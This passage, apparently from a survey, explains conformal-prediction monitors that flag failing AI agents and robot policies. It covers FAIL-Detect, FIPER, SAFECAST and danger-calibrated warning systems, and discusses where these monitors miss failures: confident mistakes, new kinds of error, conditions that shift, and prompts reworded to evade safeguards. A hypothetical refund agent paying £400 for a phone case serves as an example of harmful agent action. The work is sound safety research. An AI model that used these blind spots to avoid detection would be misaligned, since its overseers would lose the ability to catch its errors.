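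The trained model had a recall of 82% and a precision of 83%. In 54% of cases, it found the step that was wrong and gave a matching account of the error, while untrained models of similar or larger size did so in less than 10%. Detection also carried over to tasks set in simulated physical environments when the researchers left them out of training. The F1 score on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a model trained on everything. But the artificial anomalies were of the same three types in both cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the model detects unfamiliar kinds of error.

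One type of error that TrajAD learns to flag is inefficiency, such as cleaning an object twice. People often repeat steps like this, and a clerk who checked an order twice before a large refund would be showing good judgement. TrajAD flags such behaviour because its designers labelled it as an error, so an alarm isn't evidence that a human would have acted differently. Like Trajectory Guard, TrajAD has no conformal guarantee.

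*From Actions to Understanding* uses conformal p-values, but its score measures the chance of success. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older language model, for tasks in two simulated environments. At each step, they had the agent finish the task several times from that point and took the average final reward $r$ as the step's value. They computed two p-values for each step. One compares $1-r$ with the same quantity for steps known to be successful, and the other compares $r$ with the rewards of failing steps. They labeled a step "success" if its first p-value was at least 0.1 and its second was below 0.1, and "failure" if the reverse held. They left all other steps unlabeled.

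If new steps are exchangeable with the calibration steps, at most 10% of successful steps are labeled "failure", and at most 10% of failing steps are labeled "success". Predicting these labels from the model's internal activity would be much faster than simulating many futures. In the study, simple classifiers trained to do this were between 60% and 95% accurate in a simulated household, depending on the step and the layer of the network. The 10% limits do not cover the classifiers' predictions.

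The calibration data are rewards earned by the agent, so "normal" means likely to succeed. The p-values do not depend on whether the demonstrations used for fine-tuning came from people, stronger models or scripts. An agent that reached its goal in a way no person would could get a perfect score. If the shop's reward were customer satisfaction, the £400 refund for a phone case would probably count as a success.

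## Failure monitors for robots trained by imitation

Robot engineers already use conformal tests to monitor robots trained by imitation. They record people using a robot to do a task by remote control, then train a *policy* to imitate them. The policy is a program that chooses the robot's next movements from camera images and joint positions. It often works, but sometimes the robot drops a towel or misses a peg. A monitor follows each *rollout*, one complete run of the policy on a task, and raises an alarm if it seems to be going wrong.

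*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It monitors policies that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Each time the policy plans, FAIL-Detect computes a nonconformity score and compares it with a threshold that changes during the rollout.

### One rollout counts as one example

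If engineers set a separate threshold for each decision, so that 5% of successful rollouts exceed it at that decision, a rollout with 50 decisions has 50 chances of a false alarm. If the decisions were independent, 92% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm. Decisions within a rollout depend on one another, so the true figure may be lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

The engineers also cannot treat 20 rollouts of 50 decisions each as 1,000 calibration examples, because the steps within a rollout depend on one another. Swapping steps between rollouts would produce impossible sequences, such as a towel that is folded in one camera frame and unfolded in the next. Whole rollouts are exchangeable if the engineers draw the starting conditions in the same way each time and leave the policy unchanged.

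Xu and colleagues therefore reduce each rollout to one number, using a conformal method that Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed for curves. They divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which can reflect how much scores usually vary at that time. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, with score $S_j(t)$ at time $t$, they compute the worst deviation,

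$$D_j = \max_t \frac{S_j(t)-\mu_t}{s_t}.$$

If the second group has $n$ rollouts, let $h$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these deviations. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new rollout's score exceeds $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

A new rollout crosses this line at some point if and only if its worst deviation exceeds $h$. The monitor is therefore the split-conformal test from the first section, with the worst deviation as the score. If new successful rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration ones, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them trigger an alarm at any point. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* derives a similar guarantee for an earlier monitor, STAC, which measures how much a policy's successive plans differ where they overlap.

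STAC uses a constant threshold, but a band that varies over the course of the task can be more sensitive. Suppose scores average 2 with a scale of 1 while the robot reaches for a towel, and average 10 with a scale of 3 while it folds. If the band's upper edge is the average plus $h = 1.2$ times the scale, the edge is 3.2 during the reach and 13.6 during the fold. A score of 8 during the reach then triggers an alarm, but a constant threshold high enough for the fold would miss it.

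When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying band, its alarms came sooner in every setting they tested. In a simulated task where the robot puts a square nut on a rod, the average detection time fell from 352 time steps to 119. A successful run takes about 151 steps, so the original alarms came too late to be useful. Accuracy usually improved too, but in a task with two arms and a displaced camera, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of error fell from 72% to 46%.

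### Why the robot's own successes set the threshold

FAIL-Detect trains its score on human demonstrations but calibrates the threshold on successful rollouts of the policy, because the robot's actions affect what it sees next. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of where a person would have put it, the next image differs slightly from any in the demonstrations, and the policy must choose its next movement from that image. These differences can accumulate even in successful rollouts. A threshold calibrated on demonstrations would limit the rate of false alarms when a person operates the robot, but the policy's successful rollouts could trigger alarms at a higher or lower rate.

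It is hard to guess whether a threshold set on human demonstrations will be too strict or too lenient for the robot. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared the highest score in each successful policy rollout with the highest in each held-out demonstration. Across their tasks and cameras, the policy's median was 2.2% to 8.4% lower and its interquartile range was 2.2% to 60.9% narrower, so the robot looked more regular than the human demonstrators. A threshold set on the demonstrations would probably have been too lenient and let more failures through.

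*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) computes its conformal threshold from expert demonstrations. This is closer to the comparison the refund shop wants, but the false-alarm guarantee covers new demonstrations, not successful rollouts of the policy.

Calibrating on the policy's successes can also make the monitor accept behavior that no human demonstrated. If the robot always drags the towel across the table before folding it, and still succeeds, the calibration set contains the dragging and the threshold allows for it. A rollout without an alarm therefore resembles the robot's earlier successes, but not necessarily the demonstrations. The guarantee applies to only one version of the policy, so after retraining, the engineers need new rollouts or a way to reweight the old ones.

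### Two scores based on prediction error

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including a new one called logpZO. It uses *flow matching*, a way of training a network to turn data into random noise. Let $O$ be an observation, consisting of image features and the robot's joint positions, and let $Z$ be a vector of Gaussian noise. The network $f$ sees a mixture of the two and learns to predict the difference between them:

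$$O[s] = O + s(Z-O), \qquad f(O[s], s) \approx Z - O, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

For a new observation, the monitor takes a single step from $s = 0$ and uses the squared length of the result as the score:

$$\hat Z = O + f(O,0), \qquad \text{score} = \|\hat Z\|^2.$$

Xu and colleagues explain that familiar observations should end up looking like ordinary noise, and unfamiliar ones should land further from zero. With a single step, however, the score works for a slightly different reason. At $s = 0$ the mixture contains no noise, so the best prediction of $Z$ is its average, zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore output $-O$ and map every familiar observation to zero. The score is the squared error of a network that has learned to cancel out the observations in its training data.

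The main competing method, *random network distillation* (RND), measures a similar kind of error. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its outputs on the demonstrations. The score is the squared difference between their outputs. In FAIL-Detect, RND receives both the observation and the planned actions, while logpZO receives only the observation.

Both scores assume that a network will make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing ensures this. If the logpZO network learned to output the negative of its input for every observation, a dropped towel would score as low as a folded one. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, as it does for any score.

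### How well FAIL-Detect works

The simulated tasks were putting a nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to the other, and assembling a frame. Each had a familiar version and one in which the camera jumped up 10 centimetres partway through. The largest tests used 2,000 rollouts. Xu and colleagues also tested folding a towel and cleaning up a spill on a real two-armed robot, with at most 50 rollouts per setting.

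They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate what an engineer would get, because they use the best score in hindsight and an engineer has to choose one before seeing the results. In simulation, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and RND in 10. On the real robot, logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 and RND in 8. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

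Alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or an arm failing to complete a fold. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting only 57% of failures. In the frame-assembly task with the displaced camera, 47% of rollouts failed. With those error rates, 29% of the rollouts without an alarm would still be failures. A guarantee on that share would require calibration on failures too.

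The small number of real-robot rollouts also weakens the false-alarm guarantee. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5% throughout, which requires at least 19 rollouts in the group that determines $h$. On the real robot, that group had 12 to 23 rollouts, depending on the setting. With 12, even using the highest calibration deviation guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most $1/13$, or 7.7%.

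### When the conditions change

Bands calibrated in familiar conditions still worked well in simulation after the camera moved, but often not on the real robot. Xu and colleagues started the folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and gave the cleaning robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With most scores, these bands performed worse in the changed conditions, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones.

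This does not contradict the theorem, because successes with a crumpled towel are not exchangeable with successes with a flat one. The error here was on the cautious side, but a change of conditions could also lower the scores and hide failures, much as Glow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on.

Xu and colleagues could repair the bands by calibrating on successful rollouts from the new conditions. For the crumpled towel they used 17 successes, which takes about 29 attempts to collect because the policy succeeded 58% of the time. This works for changes that the engineers have foreseen and can reproduce. Recalibrating also changes what counts as normal. Many successes in the new conditions were slow or jerky, so a band that accepts them may also accept more failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these rollouts should perhaps count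 as failures.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It uses the same kind of band to monitor a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that also takes written instructions, on tasks absent from the calibration set. The scores of successful rollouts looked similar on familiar and new tasks, so the thresholds seemed to carry over. This result covers only the tasks tested, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee assumes exchangeability. To check whether a threshold carries over to another task, engineers need successful rollouts of that task, which they could instead use to calibrate directly.

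### Novelty that does no harm

A robot trained only on white towels may still fold a green one well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to avoid false alarms in such cases. It raises an alarm only if the observations are novel *and* the policy is uncertain what to do.

FIPER measures novelty by applying RND to the policy's internal representation of the images. To measure uncertainty, it samples many plans from the policy, sorts the planned positions into small cells and computes their entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell $c$. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance of the positions is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits, even if the cells are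 close together. Entropy therefore distinguishes a policy with two good options from one with no clear plan. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window so that one strange image doesn't trigger an alarm.

The false-alarm proposition follows from calibrating each score separately, so that the probability of the score ever exceeding its threshold during a new successful rollout in familiar conditions is at most $\delta$. An alarm requires the uncertainty score to exceed its threshold, so the probability of an alarm on such a rollout is also at most $\delta$, however the two scores depend on each other. The false-alarm rate will often be well below $\delta$, so the monitor is stricter about raising alarms than it needs to be and misses failures it could have caught.

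Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. They also tried raising an alarm when *either* score exceeded its threshold. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Type of threshold | Failures missed, either signal | Failures missed, both signals | Successes flagged, either signal | Successes flagged, both signals |
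|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal threshold | 7% | 41% | 57% | 13% |
| Time-varying conformal band | 2% | 28% | 82% | 16% |
| Separate threshold at each time step | 0% | 9% | 95% | 35% |

With a constant threshold, a monitor that requires both signals misses 34 more of every hundred failures but raises 44 fewer false alarms per hundred successes. Its alarms also come later. Römer and colleagues suggest that alarming on either signal may suit tasks where a failure could injure someone, but that in a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm, checking false alarms may cost more than the failures.

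Römer and colleagues' main results use the thresholds in the last row. The proposition doesn't cover these thresholds because they treat each time step separately. With them, the method has a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. The conformal band, which the proposition does cover, also reaches 78%, but its alarms come later, on average after 47% of the maximum rollout length rather than 30%. For each method, they chose the window length and type of threshold that did best on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably a little high.

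The false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% are also well above the nominal levels, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar conditions in many of the tests. They also used the same rollouts to train and calibrate RND, which may have made the thresholds too low. They acknowledge that the proposition strictly requires separate rollouts. The real tasks had only ten calibration rollouts, enough for a 10% level at best.

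An alarm rule that requires high uncertainty misses confident mistakes. If the refund agent met an unfamiliar complaint and put 99% probability on refunding £400, its uncertainty would be low and the payment would go through. FIPER is designed to let the policy act in unfamiliar conditions as long as the policy's uncertainty is low. Its novelty score is also based on the policy's successful rollouts, so the human demonstrations affect the monitor only through the policy they trained.

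*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* adds a vision-language model that checks the scene when the detector finds an anomaly and discards the alarm if the change appears harmless. This filter can only remove alarms, so any limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor misses any failure that the model misclassifies as harmless.

### Scoring what happens next in surgery

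Huang and colleagues built their monitor for surgical robots, where a single image may look normal even though something has gone wrong. Their model takes four recent images and the next few commands, and learns which image usually follows. The monitor then scores the actual next image. This is a conditional test like the refund tests described earlier, with the recent images and commands as the context.

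They tested the monitor on picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and on pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt with a real robot. For each task they calibrated on 19 successful rollouts and set the threshold at the highest score among them, which gives $\alpha = 5\%$ exactly. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failures and flagged 2 of 80 successes. An adapted version of logpZO caught 61.9% with the same number of false alarms. On average, the alarm came about a second after a failure started.

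The new monitor's advantage was largest where each image looked ordinary by itself. When the needle slipped in the gripper, it caught all 20 cases and logpZO caught 4. It did worse than logpZO when the scene was strange from the beginning, since the next image may then follow normally from the last. With needles in unfamiliar starting positions and a fixed camera, the new monitor caught 3 of 20 failures and logpZO caught 19. Overall, the new monitor caught only 46.2% of failures from the fixed camera.

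The 95.6% is less impressive than it looks. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open. The monitor caught 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. One operator provided all the demonstrations. With only 19 calibration rollouts, the false-alarm rate on any one task could be far from 5%. If the scores have no ties, the chance that it exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

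Time-varying bands were no improvement here. They eliminated the two false alarms but lowered the wrist-camera detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%. Estimating an average and a scale for each time step requires more data than estimating one threshold, and a rollout that runs slightly ahead of schedule can look odd at every step.

### Calibrating on varied conditions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier monitor, SAFE, which uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model to predict whether the rollout will fail. Unlike FAIL-Detect, SAFE trains on failures as well as successes. Before deployment, SAFECAST's engineers deliberately introduce distracting objects or reword instructions, then add the resulting rollouts to the data for both training the predictor and calibrating the band.

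As with the shop's disputes, a 5% false-alarm rate overall can hide a much higher rate in one condition. If 20% of successful rollouts involve a distracting object, the false-alarm rate among those rollouts could be as high as 25%. Even this limit applies only if the engineers included the condition and know how common it will be. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with the originals, and they say their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

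SAFECAST separated failures from successes better than SAFE in simulation and on a real robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms as $\alpha$ varies. The area was larger for SAFECAST in all four of their settings, and the difference was significant in three. In the fourth, a simulation with the model OpenVLA, the area was 0.59 for SAFE and 0.80 for SAFECAST.

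The practical benefit is less clear. On a real robot running the $\pi_0$ model, SAFECAST raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, because most rollouts failed. Adding distracting objects and rewording instructions generally worked better alone than combined with other variations, such as changes in lighting and table texture. Engineers therefore can't expect to cover every future condition just by adding more variety.

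### A "guarantee" of detection in reinforcement learning

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) appear to offer a stronger guarantee in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their agents learn from rewards instead of demonstrations, but the monitor is similar. They write that it can "guarantee a true positive rate for OOD detection" (OOD means out-of-distribution). If a positive is a novel event, this would limit how often the monitor misses one.

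The procedure doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within its human demonstrations. Prashant and colleagues train several networks to reconstruct the agent's next state from its current state. They record the reconstruction errors on further transitions from the training environment and choose a threshold that a fraction $\delta$ of these errors fall below. In use, the monitor flags a transition if every network's error reaches the threshold. Because the calibration transitions are all ordinary, the threshold can limit only false alarms, to about $1-\delta$ of ordinary transitions. Even this limit requires exchangeable transitions, but the calibration transitions follow one another in a continuous run.

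The claim is defensible if a "true positive" means a familiar transition that the monitor correctly accepts, but it is then the same as the usual false-alarm guarantee.

Prashant and colleagues' definition of novelty also rules out a general guarantee of detection. They call a transition out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Suppose a gripper slips on 10% of attempts in training and 20% in deployment. Every attempt is out-of-distribution, whether or not the gripper slips, but each one looks exactly like an attempt from training. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. A test of a single attempt with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the change at most 15% of the time, by the bound that Tibshirani and colleagues use.

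## Warning systems calibrated on unsafe behaviour

To limit the miss rate, engineers need examples of the unsafe behaviour the monitor should catch. They calibrate the conformal test's threshold on these examples instead of ordinary ones, and the guarantee then limits the share of future unsafe cases that raise no alarm. Monitors calibrated only on successful runs, like the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, limit false alarms instead.

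### The ranking argument in reverse

Suppose the refund shop has $M$ past refunds that it knows were harmful, such as payments to fraudsters, and wants to miss at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future harmful refunds. It gives each past one a nonconformity score fitted on other data. Let $k$ be the largest whole number not above $\varepsilon(M+1)$. The shop sets its threshold at the $k$-th lowest of the harmful scores and raises an alarm for any new action that scores at least as high. If $k$ is zero, it has to flag every action.

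Now suppose a new refund is harmful and exchangeable with the $M$ labelled ones. It escapes only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the $k$ lowest of all $M+1$ scores. Every position is equally likely, so

$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{harmful}) \le \frac{k}{M+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

For a miss rate of $\varepsilon$, the shop needs at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ harmful examples before the test can let anything through. That is 19 examples for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%.

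For example, suppose nine harmful refunds scored 0.8, 1.6, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.8, 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0. The last column applies each threshold to the nine ordinary refunds from the first worked example, which scored between 0.4 and 4.6.

| Miss rate allowed | Alarm threshold | Ordinary refunds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None, so every refund raises an alarm | 9 of 9 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 7 of 9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 4 of 9 |
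| 30% | 2.2 | 3 of 9 |

The original test, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, flags only scores above 4.6 and would catch two of the nine harmful refunds. No threshold on this score keeps both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate low.

A useless score, which lets nearly all bad actions through the original test, makes the reversed test flag nearly all the good ones.

### How few unsafe examples are enough

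Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their system predicts what will happen next, scores how dangerous the predicted outcome looks, and calibrates the warning threshold on past situations that turned out to be unsafe. For a miss rate of $\varepsilon$, they recommend about $1.5/\varepsilon - 1$ unsafe examples to keep false alarms low, or roughly 30 for a 5% miss rate.

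They also prove that false alarms are unavoidable with too few examples. Any rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ for every distribution must have a worst-case false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\varepsilon$. With nine examples ($M=9$) and a 5% target miss rate, this lower bound is 50%.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues tested a system that warned drivers when another vehicle was about to come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of its target, and fewer than 1% of safe situations raised an alarm. In another experiment, the system predicted when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. It missed 5% of failures with an 11% false-alarm rate, or 10% of failures with a 4% false-alarm rate. When the researchers replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, the limit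 on misses still held, but 90% to 95% of successful grasps raised an alarm.

Luo and colleagues compare their method with a standard statistical guarantee that holds with high confidence for the particular calibration set used, not just on average across calibration sets. Their formula requires about 600 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, largely because it relies on a loose inequality. With $M$ independent unsafe examples and the threshold set at the lowest unsafe score, the miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, so 59 examples are enough. With only 19, the chance of exceeding 5% can be as high as 38%.

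### One driver and a whole fleet

The guarantee requires each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but the new cases need not be independent of one another. For example, moments from one drive are related, but each can still be a fair draw from the same population of driving scenes as the calibration data.

Misses can therefore come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations a day and the miss rate is 5%. If misses are independent, the company can expect about 50 a day, and rarely more than 70. If fog makes every car's warning system fail at once, the company might have no misses on 95% of days and 1,000 a day on the rest. Both patterns satisfy the guarantee. A thousand shops using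 copies of one refund agent would be in the same position.

Luo and colleagues found little sign that misses clustered in 100 random splits of a driving dataset. At a target miss rate of 6%, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. But they took one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which would break up a cluster of misses such as one caused by a foggy evening.

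### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Luo and colleagues' method requires someone to supply a danger score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead builds one from human judgement. A person watches rollouts of a policy and stops any that become unsafe. The robot's state at that moment, such as its position, angle and velocity, is called an *error state*.

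The simplest version of Feldman and colleagues' method draws a ball of radius $r$ around each of the $M$ error states and raises an alarm when the robot enters one. This resembles Devroye and Wise's estimate of the support, but the balls surround failures instead of demonstrations. The method sets $r$ to the $k$-th smallest of the distances $r_i$ from each error state to the nearest other one, where $k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$.

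Suppose a robot has failed at 1.0, 1.3, 1.9 and 5.0 metres along an eight-metre corridor. The distances from each failure to its nearest neighbour are 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.1 metres. For a 40% miss rate, $k = 3$ and $r = 0.6$, so the alarm region runs from 0.4 to 2.5 metres and from 4.4 to 5.6 metres. For a 20% miss rate, $k = 4$ and $r = 3.1$, so the isolated failure at 5.0 metres makes the region cover the entire corridor.

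The same error states define the region and calibrate its size, which would normally break the ranking argument. A new error state has $M$ potential neighbours, but each old one has only $M-1$. A fair comparison would add the new state $x$ to the pool, so that the distance for old state $x_i$ becomes

$$\min\{r_i,\; d(x, x_i)\}.$$

All $M+1$ distances would then be computed in the same way, so the ranking argument would apply. But the threshold would depend on $x$, so the robot would have to recompute it at every step. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by using the original $r_i$. An extra neighbour can only shorten a distance, so this can only enlarge the alarm region, and the miss rate is still at most $\varepsilon$. If there are no tied distances, the enlarged region contains on average at most a fraction $1-\varepsilon+2/(M+1)$ of future errors, so it isn't much larger than necessary.

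A better version of the score subtracts the distance to the nearest *safe* state. Like the labelled outliers used earlier to improve a score, the safe states change the false-alarm rate but not the guarantee.

The guarantee extends to whole rollouts without special treatment of time. If a rollout becomes unsafe, its last state is a new error state, and the region contains that state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Checking the earlier states can only add alarms, whereas for robot monitors calibrated on successes, every extra check was another chance to break the guarantee.

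However, an alarm at the last moment counts as a success, even if it comes too late to prevent a crash. The person can compensate by stopping rollouts early, or the engineers can calibrate on the state from a few steps before the failure. The guarantee also covers only what this person would have stopped. If a refund reviewer doesn't notice that a customer has reported nine damaged phone cases since March, the system won't learn to flag such claims.

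### The quadcopter experiments

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on quadcopter drones. In one simulation, the drone's controller didn't know about four obstacles in the room, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. They calibrated the warning system on 25 collisions with $\varepsilon = 20\%$. Another 50 flights with the warning system had no collisions, although alarms were frequent. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the average miss rates stayed within the guarantee. A random forest, a standard classifier, distinguished safe from unsafe flights about as well, but it required reserving 10 of the 25 collisions for calibration.

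Another simulated drone used camera images to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The warning system compared images after reducing each to 400 numbers. Calibrated on 30 of the stopped flights, it again kept its average rate of missed warnings below the target.

They also used the region to change how the first drone flew. The table shows the results with $\varepsilon = 10\%$.

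| Use of the safety data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Switch to the actions with the lowest predicted risk, using a separately trained risk model | 50% |
| Plan routes that stay out of the region | 32% |
| Plan routes with a moderate penalty for entering it | 30% |
| Switch to following a recorded safe flight when the planned route enters it | 14% |

Staying out of the region worked less well because it changed the drone's errors. The drone avoided the places where it used to crash, and its remaining collisions were concentrated at the corners of the obstacles. Switching to a recorded safe flight leaves the controller unchanged until the first alarm, so the calibration still applies up to that point.

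If a policy becomes unsafe in a fraction $\beta$ of rollouts, at most $\varepsilon\beta$ of all rollouts, here 5.2%, become unsafe without an alarm. The collision rate can be higher, because a drone may crash despite an alarm, but it was close to 5.2% in larger tests.

For the final experiment, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for instance because the drone flew through a ladder or too low over a table. Feldman and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 9.6\%$ to bring $\varepsilon\beta$ down to 5%, then made 30 real flights over six routes and compared them with simulations of the original controller. The drone flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder, but a comparison with simulations doesn't measure how much safer the real drone became.

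### Failures of a new kind

Future unsafe cases must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of failure. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states. The proof by Feldman and colleagues gives

$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{M}{M+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

With 25 examples and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a distance of $d = 0.1$ raises the limit to 23%. If all the new errors fall where old errors could not occur, $d = 1$ and the limit exceeds 100%.

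They tested this by changing how often the drone started on each side of the room, which changed the obstacles it hit. When the calibration data included collisions from both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5%, even if one side had supplied only a quarter of the starts. When the data had no collisions from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as starts from that side became more common.

Software agents face similar shifts. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorts prompts by safety risk was 79% accurate on plainly worded prompts but only 59% on prompts reworded to evade safeguards. The warning system can also cause a shift, as it did when the drone avoided its old crash sites. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking an agent's actions changes what it proposes next, recordings made without blocking may not show how well the system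 will work.

A warning system that scores behaviour by its distance from past failures will tend to miss failures unlike them. Scoring by distance from safe behaviour may catch a new kind of failure, though without a guarantee. Feldman and colleagues tried this second approach and got many false alarms, because new starting positions were often far from any recorded safe flight.

Like the limit on false alarms, the limit on misses applies to the average across all kinds of cases. A system can meet a 5% target while missing every refund sent to the wrong bank account, if those refunds make up 5% of harmful cases and it catches the rest.

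### The cost in false alarms

The reversed test puts no limit on false alarms, and their number depends on how much information the score contains about the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One monitor used only a camera, which couldn't show whether there was rice inside. The other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They calibrated both on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12%, and each let 14% of spills happen in 50 trials. But when the bottle was empty, the monitor with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours, while the camera-only monitor allowed 18%. To meet the same target, the camera-only monitor had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability above 2%, compared with 24% for the other.

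Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of unnecessary review when unsafe cases are rare. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a phishing filter whose 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. At the 11% rate of Luo and colleagues' gripper monitor, the same analysts would receive 5,500.

### Finding enough unsafe examples

Calibration is also slow when harmful actions are rare. If one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, the shop must review about 19,000 actions to find the 19 harmful examples it needs for a 5% miss rate. The guarantee would then be that at most one action in 20,000 is both harmful and unflagged.

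A safer agent produces fewer harmful examples, but the shop can also tolerate a higher miss rate. Suppose the shop wants at most a fraction $\eta$ of all actions to be both harmful and unflagged. It can set $\varepsilon = \eta/\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the fraction of actions that are harmful, and needs about $\beta/\eta - 1$ harmful examples. To find them, it has to review about $1/\eta - 1/\beta$ actions, which is never more than $1/\eta$. If $\eta$ is one in a million, the shop might have to review nearly a million actions.

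The shop can reduce this work by over-sampling suspicious tickets, because the threshold depends only on the harmful examples. The harmful tickets it finds must still be typical of all harmful tickets. If they were mainly obvious frauds, the threshold would be too high and the warning system would miss subtler ones.

Unsafe examples can also come from simulation. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated test flights of an aircraft with uncertain handling until they had 50 that exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrated the alarm on the aircraft's state a quarter of a second before each failure, to give the pilot some time to react. In 500 further simulated flights, the average miss rate was within the guaranteed limit. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if its failures are exchangeable with the simulated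 ones.

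## A robot whose human teacher changes

The tests described so far assume that people keep behaving as they did in the calibration examples. That assumption would fail if a manager told the refund clerks to replace phone cases from Monday instead of refunding them. Adding new tickets to the old calibration set works well while clerks' habits are stable, but after a change like this it would correct the threshold only slowly, because thousands of outdated scores would stay in the set.

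*Online* conformal methods adjust the threshold after every new human action and don't assume exchangeability, but they control the error rate only on average over a long stream. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) builds such a method into ConformalDAgger, a system in which a robot asks its human teacher for help when its predictions of the teacher's actions become unreliable.

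### A threshold that follows the stream

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed lowering the level $\alpha$ after each error and raising it slightly after each success. *Quantile tracking*, a later method, moves the score threshold directly. Let $q_t$ be the threshold at time $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the human's action scores above it and 0 otherwise. For the refund shop, an error in this sense is a false alarm about a clerk. The update is

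$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 1$, each error raises the threshold by 0.9 and each success lowers it by 0.1, so the threshold stays level only if one human action in ten exceeds it.

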